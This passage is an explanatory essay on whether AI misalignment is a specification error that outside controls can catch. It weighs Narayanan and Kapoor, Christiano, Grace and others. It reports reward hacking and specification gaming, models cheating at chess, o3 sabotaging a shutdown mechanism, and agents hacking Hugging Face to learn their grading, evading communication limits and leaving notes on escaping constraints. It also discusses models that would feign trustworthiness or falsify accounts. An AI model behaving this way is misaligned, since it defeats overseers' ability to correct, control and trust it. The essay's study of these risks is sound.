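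The best-known position near this one is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe a misaligned system as one that "works as designed or commanded", but whose design or command doesn't match what people intended, which is very close to a specification error. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, when astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement made today could show whether it will happen.

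Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubt is the way organisations adopt technology. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them or breaks traffic laws, its owners will shut it down long before they trust it with anything important. They also discuss a boat-racing program that OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had made famous. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, repeatedly caught fire, and scored about 20% higher than human players. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in open-ended real situations such agents will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

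Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely mostly on controls outside the AI system, such as audits, access limits and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

However, they do not accept the whole argument. The risks they consider most important include inequality, surveillance and job losses, which can arise when people use properly working software for their own ends. The economist Daron Acemoglu is also close to this position. He suggests in the Norwegian Agenda Magasin (2026) that AI may not be taking control, and that people have built an impressive engine without making sure the car can steer and brake.

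Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. It argues that the danger lies in software that does exactly what people ask, and that existing safeguards will fail against AI agents. The two sides draw opposite lessons from the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor say it shows that regulators can respond, because it led to new circuit breakers. Brookings replies that an AI agent could learn to avoid triggering them, but gives no example of one that has.

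### What a clean record can show

Past losses are a weak guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose 300 firms have used a kind of software and none has suffered a catastrophe. If each firm had faced a 1% chance of one, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them suffered it. If ordinary errors cost each firm 1,000 and a catastrophe costs 1 million, a 1% chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of 10,000 per firm, ten times the cost of the ordinary errors. The record would also be clean if the chance were zero, so people need some other reason to choose between 1% and zero.

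Another problem with using the record of stock and pricing software is that a program that calculates a quantile of demand can't develop aims of its own. Its history would contain no such cases even if other kinds of AI were very dangerous. The second premise is therefore true of that software, but this provides almost no evidence about systems that could have such aims.

### The same error under a stronger search

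Some researchers treat the shop's errors and the feared disasters as the same problem at different scales. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases of AI systems that met an objective as written but not as intended. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down.

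They count wrong assumptions as misspecification, as well as bad objectives. A simulated robot learned to "walk" by hooking its legs together and sliding, because its designers had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics. They add that a traffic optimiser could exploit a software fault that its designers never thought of. A stock optimiser could exploit a placeholder cost of 0.01 in the same way.

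Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a better optimiser may exploit a slight error that a weaker one would miss. Suppose a formula overrates one plan in 10,000 so badly that the plan outscores every sound one. The software compares randomly chosen plans and takes the highest-scoring one.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a bad plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
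| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

A firm that tried the ten-plan version ten times would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it then bought a faster computer, it would almost always get a bad plan with the same formula. This weakens the claim that faulty systems will fail early tests, unless the firm repeats the tests after every upgrade.

The objection is much weaker for a simple order. The newsvendor shop's software will order 113 units however powerful the computer is, because it chooses only one number and has already found the best-scoring one. Extra search does harm when there are unusual decisions left to find, as there are in bus routing and, to a far greater extent, for an agent with internet access.

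*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) takes the argument furthest. It argues that some gap between intention and behaviour is inevitable, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will turn that gap into a disaster. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The proxy theorems support part of this argument, but only under conditions that may not hold. Also, not knowing how much optimisation would cause a disaster is not evidence that developers are close to that amount.

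Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences in goals may be harmless, since people's own values differ too. She compares the common argument that leaving one thing out of a list of human values could ruin the result to drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose, a mistake that image generators trained on many faces almost never make. The order-quantity formula partly supports her, since an order 10% too large adds only 0.45% to the cost. But a face generator produces typical faces, while an optimiser searches for the highest score, where errors in what it has learned matter most.

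### Who notices, and who can still change it

The third premise depends on somebody noticing the error and being able to correct it. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes how people could stop noticing errors and lose the ability to correct them, even if no machine rebels. In the first half of the essay, AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, which widens the gap between those goals and what people care about. Police forces, for example, could reduce complaints by suppressing them and increase people's sense of security by hiding failures.

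He expects people to manage for a while by improving the proxies and adding restrictions, much as an auditor would. As the systems grow more complex, people would have to automate that work too, using further measurable goals. Companies would still make money, so informed people could disagree about whether anything was wrong.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by grue_slinky, a user of the online forum LessWrong, answers with a story about George Dantzig, the inventor of the simplex algorithm. Dantzig used the algorithm to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. The critic argues that people usually find the limits of a new method in this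 way, with little harm, and asks why AI should be different. The critic also saw no sign by the end of the 2010s that the process Christiano describes had begun.

The story is good evidence that people catch absurd answers, but Dantzig could check the menu before following it. Replenishment software may place thousands of orders before anyone looks, and many wrong orders look ordinary. The health software that underestimated Black patients' needs stayed in routine use until independent researchers examined it, although its manufacturer then helped to correct it. These cases show that errors can go unnoticed for a long time, which is a much weaker claim than Christiano's that repair will eventually become impossible.

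That claim depends on who does the work. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagines a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People could not easily reverse this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the systems could stop them. On a small scale, a shop that depends on its replenishment software already has no other way to get that work done, but a solver never acts to prevent its own correction.

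### Written objectives and learned ones

A stock optimiser has an objective that somebody wrote. If the owner finds that a missed sale costs 12 rather than 6, a programmer can correct the formula, and the next order will be 125. The programmer can do this without the software's cooperation, and anyone can check the change by reading one line.

Developers of a trained model also write a formula, but it scores the model's behaviour during training. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, until the behaviour scores well. Maier and colleagues criticise the common assumption that the resulting model will pursue the formula itself. They cite an image model that had learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, which its developers had not asked for, and that could fail when the background changed.

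The same thing could happen with goals. Suppose a firm trains a model to run a shop and rewards it for real profit, which accountants measure without error. During training the model has no access to the accounts. A model that pursues profit will then make the same decisions, and earn the same rewards, as one that pursues a high figure in the accounts. If the shop later lets the model edit its accounts, only the second kind of model will falsify them. The reward formula was right, and more training of the same kind could not have separated the two. The toy shop had a similar problem when it cut its price in every holiday week, but its owner could at least read the false elasticity in the software.

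Explaining the error to a language model may not help either. The newsvendor shop's software only lacked a piece of information, but a language model may be able to describe exactly what the owner wants and still do something else.

A correctly working solver cannot return a plan that breaks a constraint, but a language model might not follow an instruction. Firms can still impose hard limits from outside the model, for example by refusing any payment above a certain amount.

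The second half of *What failure looks like* concerns models that seek influence for its own sake. Such a model would do well in training because good results would help it gain influence, and testing whether it seems trustworthy would reward it for appearing so. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such models. He sees some hope in the fact that training changes models gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to pretend. He sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all, which makes it hard to assign real incidents to one side of the debate.

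### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some trained models have pursued a score or a task in ways their developers did not intend. Bondarenko and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes cheated at chess without being prompted to. In the same year, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and the share of runs was small, but an optimisation solver would not sabotage a shutdown mechanism at all.

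The largest incident became public in July 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts that hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

Some experts see this as a specification error. "The model here was doing what it was asked," said Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Justin Cappos explains in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models will use any available means to reach an assigned goal unless their developers explicitly train them not to. *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists facts that favour this reading but does not offer them as an excuse for the incident. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, OpenAI had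 switched off some of their usual safeguards, and it may have set up the test environment badly.

This reading explains the search for the grading method well, since the score was a proxy for skill and the agents pursued the score. It explains some of the other behaviour less well. Kapoor and Narayanan mention agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions on doing so. Reuters reported that an agent in OpenAI's internal tests left notes on how agents could free themselves from constraints, though it is not known whether this was connected with the attack. If a model breaks a rule that its developers have stated, adding the rule to the specification is not enough to fix the problem. Still, agents that break rules to score well on a test are very different from a system that hides its aims for years.

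### What would change their minds

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and three authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly transforms the world. All five accept that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that nobody should give current systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They disagree about whether outside controls will still work as AI becomes much more capable.

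Narayanan and Kapoor say in the joint statement that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that matches the best humans at virtually everything. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, predicts self-improvement within two to ten years and argues that it would make Narayanan and Kapoor's supposed limits on AI irrelevant. Impressive test results alone would not change the pair's view, since they write in their guide that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Their critics could also hold their position if effects were slow, because *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the impact of AI may be gradual only at first.

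A more telling observation for the narrower claim about ordinary errors would be a deployed system that passed competent audits and then caused a large loss by evading its operators' attempts to correct it. A badly configured test environment would not be enough.

It is harder to say what should reassure people who fear a catastrophe. Christiano warns that if developers are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve as a warning. He may be right, but then years without a disaster would be little reassurance. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to arguments of this kind in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the matter, because critics of their company, Mechanize, which published the essay, say the company's work will destroy the world.

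Grace makes the dispute easier to test by describing what the world would look like if each of her objections were right. Capable AI systems would run businesses or direct traffic without trying to gain control of anything else. Models trained to care about what particular people care about would usually do so, as far as anyone could tell. This last prediction is hard to test because a model that only pretended to care would look the same.

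Developers could test whether they can detect wrong goals by training models with hidden ones and asking auditors who don't know the goals to find them. If the auditors found all of 59 independently planted goals, developers could be about 95% confident that the auditors would miss fewer than one in twenty goals of that kind. People who fear a catastrophe should worry less if the results stayed that good as models became more capable, but even people who trust audits should worry more if the results got worse. A goal that arose by accident might still be harder to find than a planted one.
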